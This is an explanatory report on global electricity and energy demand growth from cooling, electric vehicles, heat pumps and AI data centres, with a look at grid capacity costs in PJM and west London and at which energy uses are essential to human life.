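The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that annual electricity demand for cooling will rise by 1,700 TWh by 2035, according to EconoTimes' *Building Cooling Needs Are Overtaking Heating Needs, IEA Says* (2026). Alvy's *La demanda de aire acondicionado ya supera a la de calefacción* (2026) gives the rise as from 3,000 to 4,700 TWh. The previous year's outlook projected an increase of almost 1,500 TWh, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025*. But that projection assumed only the policies already in force, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much the IEA has changed its view.

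Income and heat both drive the increase in demand for air conditioning. In emerging and developing economies outside China, 85% of households are exposed to high temperatures, but fewer than 20% own an air conditioner, according to EconoTimes. Many of these families will buy one as soon as they can afford it. If 100 million households each bought one that used 1,000 kWh a year, they would add 100 TWh of annual demand, more than the world's data centres added in 2025. Air conditioners that removed 50% more heat per unit of electricity would provide the same cooling with 67 TWh.

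The IEA also modelled a case with stronger, longer and more frequent heatwaves. These add another 700 TWh of demand, about as much as the increase for data centres in the Base Case. The extra demand would come mainly in the hottest weeks, so it would raise peak demand by a larger percentage than yearly consumption. Even without it, the IEA expects the world's peak electricity demand to rise by around 40% by 2035, largely because of cooling.

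Demand for cooling, measured in useful energy, will overtake demand for heating in 2026, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Alvy adds that heating still consumes more energy to deliver its output. A typical boiler needs about 3.3 times as much final energy as a typical air conditioner to provide the same amount of useful energy.

This also explains why cooling accounts for 40% of the growth in the world's useful energy over the next decade. If air conditioners remove three units of heat per unit of electricity, another 1,700 TWh of electricity would remove about 5,100 TWh of heat. That electricity equals only 1.3% of the final energy the world used in 2025.

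### Electric vehicles and heat pumps: more electricity but less energy

The IEA's 2025 *Global EV Outlook* estimated that electric vehicles used about 180 TWh of electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use about 780 TWh in 2030. That would add about 600 TWh in six years, compared with 465 TWh for data centres between 2025 and 2030.

Electricity demand from electric vehicles follows sales with a delay, because a car typically stays on the road for fifteen years or more and even a sharp rise in electric sales changes the fleet slowly. At 13,000 km a year and 0.2 kWh per kilometre, 100 million electric cars use 260 TWh. An increase of 2,000 TWh would take several hundred million more cars, as well as many electric lorries and buses, which use far more energy per kilometre.

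Government policy and the price of oil affect electric vehicle sales. Disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil exports, has caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Evans reports that many countries now see electrification as a way to make their energy supply more secure. Countries at the November climate talks in Turkey nevertheless failed to adopt a goal for electricity to meet 35% of energy use by 2035, and the IEA's main scenarios changed little from the year before.

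Heat pumps will add much less demand than air conditioners. If cooling and heating now provide about the same amount of useful energy, the world's buildings need roughly 9,000 TWh of heat a year. Supplying a tenth of that with heat pumps would take about 300 TWh of electricity. To add as much demand as air conditioners, heat pumps would have to take over more than half of the world's heating within ten years. The increase would be even smaller where heat pumps replaced electric heaters rather than boilers.

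Electric vehicles and heat pumps raise electricity demand but lower total energy demand. A petrol car uses about three times as much energy per kilometre as an electric one, so 2,000 TWh of charging would replace about 6,000 TWh of petrol and diesel, cutting final energy use by about 4,000 TWh. Air conditioners and data centres mostly don't replace fuel-burning machines, so nearly all their growth adds to total energy demand. Of the three, air conditioning will add the most to total energy demand.

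### Data centres: chip supply and demand for AI

In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. A year earlier, it had projected 945 TWh for 2030. The November outlook gives about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) also describes a doubling. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to grow more slowly than their electricity use because power supplies will become cleaner.

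Even if data centres double their electricity use, they will make up only a small part of the growth in global demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) forecasts that total consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, or about 1,050 TWh a year. Data centres would add an average of 93 TWh a year to 2030, which fits the IEA's estimate that they will account for less than 10% of growth from 2024 to 2030, behind industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

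The four cases to 2035 differ in how fast people adopt AI, how efficient the equipment becomes and how quickly companies can build:

- **Base Case.** Consumption reaches about 1,200 TWh. Most of the growth comes before 2030.
- **Lift-Off.** People adopt AI faster, and companies find it easier to get equipment and grid connections. Consumption is about 45% higher than in the Base Case.
- **High Efficiency.** People use just as much AI as in the Base Case, but better hardware, software and buildings save more than 15% of the electricity.
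- **Headwinds.** AI adoption is disappointing, and local bottlenecks delay construction. Consumption levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030, because efficiency gains offset most of the growth in use.

Equipment shortages will limit how fast data centres' electricity demand can grow over the next few years. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the April report, lists waiting times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. The IEA therefore scaled back the Lift-Off case for the near term. After 2030, manufacturers may have expanded enough to remove these limits, and the IEA thinks demand could be even higher.

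Financing could limit the growth of data centres before 2035. Large technology companies can no longer pay for all the new ones from their own funds, so construction depends on what lenders and investors expect AI to earn. If those expectations fell, data centres' electricity use would grow more slowly, even if chips were plentiful.

### American forecasts for 2030

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab project that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI's range is 9% to 17%. These shares depend on everyone else's consumption as well, so converting them to terawatt-hours takes an assumption about other users:

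data centre electricity = share ÷ (1 − share) × electricity used by everyone else

Everyone else used about 3,900 TWh in 2024. The lower figures below are based on that use staying the same, and the higher figures are based on it growing by 1% a year.

| Forecast for 2030 | Share of US electricity | TWh |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 Base Case | 9–10% | about 420 |
| Smith and colleagues, low | 9.5% | 410–430 |
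| Smith and colleagues, central | 11.8% | 520–550 |
| Smith and colleagues, high | 15.3% | 700–750 |
| EPRI, low | 9% | 390–410 |
| EPRI, high | 17% | 800–850 |

EPRI's shares are of electricity generated rather than used, so its figures in terawatt-hours should be slightly higher.

The IEA's figure is close to the bottom of both American ranges. If Berkeley Lab's central projection is right and the IEA is right about other countries, the world's data centres will use about 1,050 to 1,080 TWh in 2030 instead of 950. Berkeley Lab's projection is sensitive to its assumptions about idle servers, and alternative values could raise it by a fifth. That is over 100 TWh, more than the increase in electricity use by all the world's data centres in 2025.

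Data centres would add more than 150 TWh between 2025 and 2030 even in the low forecasts. Home air conditioning would add about 90 TWh in ten years if it kept growing at its past rate of 2.9% a year. Electric cars and light trucks use only 24 TWh now, and would use about 150 TWh if they made up a tenth of the fleet. Electric vehicles could catch up with data centres by 2035 if sales recovered strongly, but catching up by 2030 would require Americans to replace their cars much faster than they do now.

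The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, more than half in Japan and up to a fifth in Malaysia. Japan's data centres add only about 15 TWh between 2024 and 2030, so their share is high mostly because the country's other demand is growing so little.

EIA's projections run to 2050 and have usually been more cautious. In the main case of its 2025 outlook, computing rises from 8% of commercial electricity in 2024 to 20% in 2050. A fifth of today's commercial electricity is about 300 TWh. Commercial electricity use will presumably be higher by 2050, and data centres also need power for cooling, but this growth is still far slower than Berkeley Lab projects. The outlook's alternative cases mostly vary economic growth, fuel supplies and technology costs, so the spread between them is a poor measure of the uncertainty in AI demand.

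### Why the data centre forecast is the least certain

The projected increase in demand from data centres is nearly six times as large in the Lift-Off case as in Headwinds, at more than 1,200 TWh compared with 215 TWh. The heat-wave case raises the projected increase for cooling by only 40%, though it changes one assumption while the data centre cases change several. The uncertainties in cooling are also better understood, because forecasters know roughly how many people live in hot places and what happens to air conditioner sales when incomes rise.

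The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres still rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell exactly tenfold that year, those data centres did about fifteen times as much work as in 2024.

A forecast of electricity use then depends on a small difference between two large growth rates. If the amount of AI work grew fifteenfold every year and efficiency tenfold, electricity use would be 7.6 times as high after five years. If the work grew twelvefold instead, electricity use would be 2.5 times as high. This calculation is simplified, since an average "task" today may be a long job for an AI agent rather than a short answer. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to roughly triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, but nobody can predict either growth rate accurately enough to rule out a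 much higher or lower result.

AI's indirect effects are even more uncertain and could be larger. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, though *The IEA Weighs in* gives the range as 0.9% to 2.6%. One per cent of today's final energy is about 1,300 TWh, nearly twice the Base Case increase for data centres. The IEA also estimates that using AI to run factories, buildings and power systems better could save over 13 EJ, or 3,600 TWh, if companies overcome obstacles such as a lack of digital skills and poor data.

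### Forecasts that failed

In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that American data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if efficiency trends continued. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014.

The forecast failed for two main reasons. Companies bought fewer servers than expected after the 2008 financial crisis. Efficiency also improved faster than the trend, as operators began running several virtual machines on one physical server and moved work from small server rooms to large cloud data centres that needed much less cooling. In the IEA's Headwinds case, demand levels off in a similar way in the 2030s.

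Berkeley Lab then made the opposite mistake in 2016, when it projected that data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, assuming that efficiency would keep offsetting growth. It later estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018 and used more than twice as much in 2023. The largest savings from the move to the cloud were over by then, and companies had begun to install power-intensive servers for AI.

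Recent forecasts of data centre demand have also been wrong in both directions. Ireland's data centres have used much less electricity than the IEA forecast. In 2024, EPRI projected that data centres would use 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030. The low end of its 2026 range is close to the high end of that earlier one.

Forecasts of total demand are not much steadier. In its 2024 outlook, the IEA raised its main projection of world electricity demand by 6%, or 2,200 TWh, from the previous year's, according to Latitude Media's *IEA*. Judging by the size of the total, this projection is for the mid-2030s. The revision was larger than the increase the agency now expects from air conditioning by 2035, and three times the increase it expects from data centres.

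## Do data centres compete with homes for power?

Data centres compete with homes for electricity wherever power plants or lines are close to capacity at the busiest hours. They have raised electricity costs in the eastern United States and helped delay new housing in west London. On a grid with spare capacity, a data centre's large, steady demand can lower everyone's costs.

Yearly totals can't show which of these will happen. A grid needs enough power plants and lines to meet its peak demand, the highest power that customers draw at one moment. Heating and cooling peak on a few very cold or very hot days, while data centres draw nearly the same power all year.

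### How the same energy can need five times the capacity

A load factor is a customer's average power divided by its peak power. It links yearly energy to the capacity a grid needs:

peak power = yearly energy ÷ (8,760 hours × load factor)

A data centre with a peak demand of 1 gigawatt (GW) and a load factor of 90% uses about 7.9 TWh a year. Suppose a region's air conditioners use the same energy in a year but have a load factor of 18%, because they are off for most of the year. They would then need about 5 GW at their peak.

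The table gives the cost of that difference at the price set in the latest capacity auction at PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Power plant owners will receive $325 a day for each megawatt they keep available, according to PJM (2026).

| | Data centre | Air conditioners |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly energy | 7.9 TWh | 7.9 TWh |
| Load factor | 90% | 18% |
| Peak | 1 GW | 5 GW |
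| Yearly cost of capacity | $119 million | $593 million |
| Capacity cost per kWh | 1.5 cents | 7.5 cents |

Fuel is an additional cost, and power lines also have to be large enough for peak demand. The data centre is therefore much cheaper to supply per kilowatt-hour than the air conditioners. If both customers paid the same flat price, the data centre's bill would cover part of the cost of supplying the air conditioners.

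The 18% load factor is an assumption, but it fits the American data. Home cooling averaged 29 GW over 2020 and 86 GW in July. An 18% load factor implies a peak of about 160 GW, a little under twice the July average, which is plausible for a hot afternoon. EPRI's estimate of the 2024 peak for all US data centres, quoted by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, is 21–22 GW. That is about the same as their average power, based on estimates of their yearly consumption.

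A new data centre can be hard to accommodate even if its cost per kilowatt-hour is low. The power plants that serve today's air conditioners already exist, while a new data centre adds nearly its full power to the peak in both summer and winter. Extra air conditioners add only to the summer peak, and extra heat pumps used for heating only to the winter one.

### Clusters of data centres and the west London homes

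A town can run short of power even when the country has enough overall. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) project that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand from six large technology companies' data centres in 2030. They divide the data centres' demand in each region by the region's generating capacity to get a stress index. The index is close to 0.5 in Ireland and above 0.25 in Oregon, but below 0.1 in Texas and Japan. The ranking is more useful than the exact values because the team used a language model to infer future data centre locations from company reports and news.

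Data centres can greatly increase a single utility's peak demand. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite a data centre campus in Indiana associated with a rise in peak demand from 2.8 GW to over 7 GW. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) attributes what looks like the same increase to a "handful" of data centres.

West London is the best-known case of homes waiting for power. In July 2022, the Financial Times reported that the Greater London Authority had warned housing developers about a shortage of grid capacity in Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow. Some new developments faced a wait until the mid-2030s. Data centre operators had applied for large amounts of capacity in the area, which has good fibre-optic connections along the M4 motorway. The shortage was in the high-voltage network that supplies these boroughs, which takes years to reinforce.

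Network companies in Britain allocated grid capacity largely in the order in which customers applied, so data centres could claim the remaining capacity before a housing developer applied. If each new home adds 2 kW to the evening peak, one 50-megawatt data centre takes as much capacity as 25,000 homes.

The Authority and the network companies later found ways to connect many of the homes sooner, for example by letting smaller developments go ahead and supplying larger ones in stages. So the data centres mostly delayed housing rather than preventing it, and they were only part of the cause. The network could have supplied both the homes and the data centres if it had expanded in time.

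The IEA notes that data centres often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. Homes may then have to wait for capacity that is reserved but not yet used.

### Could data centres use the grid's spare capacity?

American grids are built to meet rare peaks in demand, so they have a lot of spare capacity the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues, at Duke University, calculated how much new demand this capacity could meet if the new customers cut their use at the busiest hours. They studied 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand.

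1. They took hourly demand in each area from 2016 to 2024. On average, the areas used 53% of their peak.
2. They set a ceiling for summer and another for winter, equal to the highest demand recorded in that season over the nine years.
3. They added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the ceiling, they cut the new load by the excess.
4. They adjusted the size of the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could have used in a year, averaged over the nine years.

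For example, if the ceiling is 100 GW and existing demand in a given hour is 95 GW, a new 10 GW load has to halve its use for that hour.

| Share of new load's energy cut | New load that fits (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but most of the cuts are partial. In 88% of the affected hours, the new load keeps at least half its power. Computing can continue during a cut because a data centre can switch to its own generators or batteries, or move work to another site.

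In EPRI's highest scenario, peak demand from US data centres reaches 94 GW in 2030, about 72 GW more than in 2024. That growth would just fit within the 76 GW.

The estimate's biggest weakness is that it ignores transmission. A data centre could stay within a region's ceiling and still overload the lines around it, as in west London. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a first-order estimate. They also say the estimate could be too low, because grid operators keep reserves above the highest demand they have seen.

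The average also hides the worst days. In the hour that set the seasonal record, existing demand alone reached the ceiling, so the new load would have had to shut off completely. The method also compares demand only with past demand, so it misses hours when demand is moderate but many power plants have broken down, which can happen in a severe cold spell.

Ordinary growth in demand may already have used some of the spare capacity. PJM's demand reached a record 168.2 GW on 2 July 2026, nearly 3 GW above a record from almost two decades earlier, according to Fortune (2026). The earlier record predates the study's data, so PJM has now exceeded the study's summer ceiling without adding the flexible load that Norris and colleagues considered.

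Practical tests have been encouraging but small. In 2025, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips in Phoenix, Arizona, by 25% for three hours while demand was high. The cluster draws well under a megawatt. Most data centres have avoided programmes that pay customers to cut their power use, partly because the payments were too small to offset their contractual penalties for interruptions. Operators can delay training a model by a few hours, but most AI computing now goes to answering users, which they can't delay.

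Making flexibility a condition of connection has also been difficult. According to the trade news site Utility Dive, PJM proposed a class of large customers for which it would not buy capacity in advance, but dropped the idea in 2025 after wide opposition. PJM's newer "Connect and Manage" proposal would let large customers connect if they can operate flexibly when the grid is short of power.

### When new demand raises prices and when it lowers them

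The IEA finds that growth in demand can raise or lower electricity prices. Prices tend to rise where supply is tight, because serving new customers requires new plants and lines. They can fall where there is spare capacity, because new customers share the cost of existing equipment.

Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 TWh a year, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed costs. Data centres then buy another 10 TWh a year. If the existing plants and lines can supply this, the fixed cost falls to 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the grid needs new equipment costing $2 billion a year, it rises to 10.9 cents for everyone, unless the data centres pay for that equipment.

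Steady demand helps utilities because it keeps expensive equipment in use. But the IEA considers data centres a special challenge because they are large, clustered and much quicker to build than power plants. Their eventual peak demand is also uncertain, so a utility can build too little or too much.

### What data centres have added to bills in PJM

For its capacity auctions, PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve and pays plant owners to be available. All plants receive the same price, which rises steeply when there are barely enough of them to cover the forecast demand and reserve. Utilities and other suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

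PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. The price has been at or above $325 in the three auctions since, and would have gone higher without a temporary cap. Utility Dive reported that the cap cut the cost of the 2027/2028 auction alone by $9.9 billion.

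The July 2026 auction, for 2028/2029, still left PJM 6,831 megawatts, or about 4%, short of its reliability requirement. That requirement allows for one shortage in ten years, so missing it means thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts. High prices attracted only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, equipment shortages and uncertainty about future demand and auction rules. PJM acknowledges in its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) that the cap may also have discouraged some investment.

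Data centres account for more than the whole shortfall. Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's markets, puts their demand in the 2028/2029 forecast at 21,470 megawatts in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026). About 16,400 megawatts of that was added on top of the demand already included in the forecast from past use. These additions grew by about 3,400 megawatts between the last two auctions, while the total forecast grew by about 2,000, so expected demand from everyone else seems to have fallen.

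Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion total to data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the total. Customers won't pay exactly these sums, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price.

Data centres have a smaller but clear effect on current costs. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. It would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on the capacity auctions. The difference is 1.1 cents per kWh, or about $9 a month for a home that uses 10,000 kWh a year.

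Homes probably pay more than that average suggests, because their demand is more concentrated at the peak. If a home draws 3.5 kW when the grid is busiest and its supplier passes on the full cost, the jump in the capacity price to $269.92 would add about $26 a month to its bill. The research firm SemiAnalysis similarly estimates $25 to $30, though both figures cover the whole rise in the capacity price, not only data centres' part. Per kilowatt-hour, the same rise costs a customer with an 18% load factor five times as much as one with a 90% load factor. So when data centres make capacity scarce, the cost per kilowatt-hour rises more for air conditioning than for computing.

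Wholesale power costs rose by $38 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The $11 attributed to data centres is at most 29% of that increase. The electricity itself, as opposed to capacity, accounted for $23, largely because of a spike in January and February. However, the $11 leaves out any effect that data centres have on the price of electricity itself or on transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026).

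Retail bills reflect all these causes. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025, which Lahvis and colleagues attribute partly to capacity prices.

PJM and its critics disagree about how to protect other customers. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that they alone pay for the plants they need. PJM instead planned an extra "backstop" auction to cover the capacity shortfall. It said the plan's success depends on states preventing costs from shifting to their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removes data centres from its demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars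 (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### The argument that data centres don't crowd out homes

Many in the technology industry blame outdated grid rules for these problems. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argues this in detail in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*.

ITIF argues that the queue for grid connections exaggerates data centres' demand. Developers often apply in several places for one project and withdraw the spare applications later, so much of the demand in the queue will never exist. This is a good reason to distrust claims that data centres make up over 90% of new requests for power. But ITIF concedes that speculative data centre applications still delay housing and hospitals in the same queue. In west London, too, homes could lose their place to a data centre long before it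 used its full capacity.

ITIF compares PJM with Texas, where data centres are also growing quickly but household bills have not jumped as much. Texas pays generators for the electricity they deliver, without a capacity auction, so a forecast alone can't trigger a charge. In PJM, customers pay in advance for capacity for data centres that may never open. In the SemiAnalysis article *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's model cost its residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

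PJM's rules made the increase larger, but they did so in combination with new demand from data centres. The market monitor estimates that the last four auctions would have cost $29.4 billion less under the same rules without data centres. Comparing PJM with Texas doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because Texas also connects new power plants more easily, and Chen and colleagues expect data centres to take up a much smaller share of its generating capacity than of Virginia's. Customers in Texas face a different risk, since prices there can rise sharply when power is short.

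ITIF's strongest point is that data centres can be more flexible than homes. A family can't postpone cooling during a heatwave as easily as a company can postpone training a model. If data centres in PJM could reliably cut about a third of their forecast demand at the peak, that would roughly cover the 6,831-megawatt shortfall. But so far PJM has had to plan for most of that demand as if it were inflexible.

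ITIF also expects more data centres to generate their own power, and cites a McKinsey estimate that this could meet up to 30% of their new demand by 2030. Progress is uncertain, as the IEA's satellite tracking shows developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned on-site gas projects in the United States. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in use. Gas turbines are already scarce, so data centres that leave the grid still compete for them with the utilities that supply homes.

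## Which energy uses are essential to human life?

People need some heating, cooling and transport to stay healthy and take part in society, but no sector is essential as a whole. An energy use is essential if losing it would threaten someone's life, health or basic standard of living, and discretionary otherwise. Philosophers, engineers, health researchers and economists each have their own test for telling the two apart, and the tests sometimes give different results.

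| Test | Heating | Cooling | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral: does a basic need depend on it, with no reasonable alternative? | Yes, up to adequate warmth | Yes, in dangerous heat | Yes, where people can't otherwise reach work, school or a doctor |
| Engineering: how much does a decent life take each year? | Up to 0.9 GJ, including cooling | Included under heating | 2.1–5.4 GJ |
| Health: do people die without it? | Strong evidence | Strong evidence for very hot days | Mixed |
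| Economic: does its share of spending fall as incomes rise? | Usually | Often not in poor countries | Often not, especially for flights |

The energy figures are per person, and a gigajoule (GJ) is 278 kWh.

### The moral test: subsistence and luxury

The philosopher Henry Shue (1993), in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, distinguished the greenhouse gas emissions people need for a minimally adequate life from those they could do without. At the time, many economists wanted to cut emissions wherever it cost least. But if a carbon price makes fuel more expensive, a poor family might have to stop heating its home while a rich family pays and keeps flying. That would cut emissions at low cost by depriving the poor family of something it needs. Shue considers it morally unacceptable to ask the poor to give up subsistence emissions so that the rich can keep their luxury ones, according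 to a summary by PTRG (2017), a political theory group at the University of Edinburgh.

Clean energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel, so meeting a basic need no longer has to cause emissions. In a later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, Shue argues that the distinction between subsistence and luxury still matters, but that it now applies to energy rather than emissions.

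Under this test, an energy use is essential if it serves a vital interest and there is no reasonable way to serve that interest with less energy. Heating a living room to 18°C is essential if the flat is draughty and the tenant can't insulate it. Heating it to 25°C usually isn't, because a healthy person can stay warm enough at a lower temperature by wearing a jumper.

Which energy uses people can reasonably be expected to give up depends on where they live. Someone on a remote farm could cycle 30 km to the shops, but few people would demand it, so at least some of the farmer's driving is essential. The same drive isn't essential for someone who lives next to a tram stop. The philosopher Christian Baatz points out that societies can lock themselves into high emissions, for example by building suburbs that people can only leave by car.

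The moral test leaves many cases unsettled because people disagree about which interests are vital. The philosophers Dominic Roser and Christian Seidel compare a very poor person's bus ride to look for work with an intercontinental flight to a brother's wedding. The bus ride is clearly a subsistence use. The flight is a luxury if only survival and health count as vital, but perhaps not if a decent life includes attending major family events.

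Len Doyal and Ian Gough argue in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991) that everyone needs physical health and autonomy, because people who lack them suffer serious harm and can't take part in society. The goods and services that meet these needs, which they call "satisfiers", vary with culture and technology. For example, everyone needs to stay warm enough to be healthy, but a gas boiler, a heat pump or thick insulation can each help with that.

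On this view, transport is further removed from basic needs than heating is. People need work, medical care and company rather than travel itself, and how far they travel to reach them depends largely on how their town is laid out.

### The engineering test: decent living energy

Decent living energy is the estimated energy one person needs each year for a basic but adequate standard of living. *Energy requirements for decent living in India, Brazil and South Africa* (Rao, Min and Mastrucci, 2019) estimates it at about 12 to 24 GJ per person in those three countries. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to 119 countries and estimates the lowest figure that the best technology would allow in 2050.

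The starting point is a list of goods and services that Rao and Min drew up in 2018. An item belongs on the list if it meets a basic need, doesn't stop other people from meeting theirs, and is either the only way to meet that need or the one that people worldwide overwhelmingly prefer. Phones qualify because people now need them to take part in society.

The researchers then multiply the amount of each item by the energy needed per unit. For example, they allow each person 15 square metres of floor space in a home for four people. An excellent new building in a cold country might use 17 kWh per square metre a year for heating and cooling. At that rate, each person needs 15 × 17 = 255 kWh a year, or about 0.9 GJ.

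The minimum averages 15.3 GJ of final energy per person per year worldwide, or 11.6 kWh a day. National figures range from 13.0 to 18.4 GJ, depending mostly on climate and how far people have to travel. In 2025, the world used about 57 GJ per person, nearly four times the average minimum.

| Purpose | GJ per person per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 3 | farming, processing, delivery, cooking, refrigeration |
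| Travel | 3 | making and powering vehicles, building roads and railways |
| Housing | 1.5 | construction, heating, cooling, lighting |
| Health care | 1.5 | hospitals, medicines, emergency transport |
| Hygiene | 1.5 | hot water, water supply, waste |
| Clothing, schools and communication | nearly 2 | includes phones, laptops, networks and data centres |
| Other | 3 | power supply equipment, shops, freight |

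The values are approximate, so they don't add up exactly to 15.3 GJ.

The supplement to *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* estimates that networks and data centres account for 0.35 to 0.39 GJ, about twice as much as making and running phones and laptops. The estimate predates ChatGPT and includes no separate allowance for AI.

Heating and cooling take surprisingly little. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues put the total for all the world's homes at about 5 EJ a year, or 0.5 GJ per person. That is less than the 0.67 GJ they allow for making and washing clothes and linen. Americans use far more than the decent living allowance on heating, cooling and travel:

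| Use | Decent living (GJ per person) | United States (GJ per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling the home | up to 0.9 | 17 |
| Hot water at home | 0.7–1.6 | 6 |
| Powering cars | 0.2–0.9 | 47 |
| Powering flights | 1.0 | 10 |

The figures in the American column are national totals for 2020 (homes) and 2022 (travel), divided by population. Per person, heating and cooling American homes takes slightly more energy than the entire decent living budget, and driving takes three times that budget.

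Most of the gap in heating comes from assumptions about buildings. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues imagine a world where all homes have been replaced with very well insulated ones. An American in an existing house can't get through a cold winter on 0.9 GJ, so much of the heating that person uses today is essential, although better construction could have made it unnecessary.

The travel allowance is 4,900 to 15,000 km per person a year, depending on how densely populated the country is. That includes about 1,000 km on foot or by bicycle and one return flight of roughly 1,600 km each way every three years. Most of the rest is by train and bus, and 500 to 2,500 km is by car, with three people in each. Averaged over three years, the flight uses about 1 GJ a year, twice as much as heating and cooling the home.

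The figure of 15 GJ depends heavily on such assumptions. Smaller households, more floor space, more meat and more flying raise the average to about 24 GJ. Less advanced technology alone raises it to 26 GJ, and both changes together raise it to about 40 GJ. In 1985, the physicist José Goldemberg and colleagues estimated about 30 GJ. All of these estimates are well below average use in rich countries, so that comparison is more reliable than any single figure for the minimum.

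About 100 of the 119 countries already use more energy than they need, by the model's estimate, for everyone to live decently, but some people in them use far more than they need and others far less. Poor countries would also need energy to build the housing and infrastructure they lack. Sun-Connect's *Is fighting poverty compatible with fighting climate change* reports an estimate of 290 EJ for all such construction by 2040, about three quarters of what the world uses in a year. Roughly half would go to housing and a quarter to transport.

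### The health test: who dies without heating or cooling?

**Air conditioning in the United States.** The best long-run evidence on cooling comes from *Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016). The paper matches monthly deaths in each US state with daily temperatures from 1900 to 2004, then compares months that had unusually many hot days with the same month in the same state in other years. This controls for lasting differences between states, such as Florida's older population.

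Days with an average temperature above 80°F (27°C) became about 75% less deadly over the century, and almost all of the improvement came after 1960. If hot days were still as dangerous as they were before 1960, about 20,000 more Americans would die each year.

Air conditioning spread through American homes in the same period, at different speeds in different states. Barreca and colleagues found that it explains essentially the whole improvement, and that the spread of electricity and the number of doctors don't. Their study wasn't a randomized experiment, so something else that spread alongside air conditioning could in principle be responsible.

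Three further results make that unlikely. Air conditioning made no difference to deaths on days below 80°F. It protected people over 65 more than younger people. It also reduced deaths from heart and lung disease, which heat makes worse, but not deaths from car accidents or infections.

Not all cooling counts as essential. Air conditioners run on many days when the average temperature is below 80°F, and the study found no sign that they save lives on those days.

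**Heating prices in the United States.** *The Mortality Effects of Winter Heating Prices* (Chirakijja, Jayachandran and Ong, 2023) uses changes in gas prices as a natural experiment to test whether cheaper heating reduces winter deaths. About 58% of American households heat with gas and 30% with electricity, and the mix varies a lot between counties. When gas becomes cheaper relative to electricity, heating prices fall in counties that rely on gas and change little elsewhere. If cheaper heating saves lives, winter deaths should fall more in the counties that rely on gas.

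They did. Between 2005 and 2010, the price of gas fell by 42% relative to electricity, mostly because of shale gas. The calculation from there to a number of deaths has three steps:

1. A 1% rise in the heating price raises winter deaths by 0.032%. The fall in the gas price therefore cut winter deaths in gas-heated homes by about 1.7%.
2. Since 58% of homes heat with gas, winter deaths in the whole country fell by about 1.0%.
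3. That is about 0.4% of deaths over the full year, or 12,500 people.

Heating prices had almost no effect on deaths outside winter, as one would expect if cold homes are the cause. The winter effect was mainly on deaths from heart and lung disease. It didn't just bring forward deaths that would have happened a few weeks later, and it seems to have been larger in poor communities.

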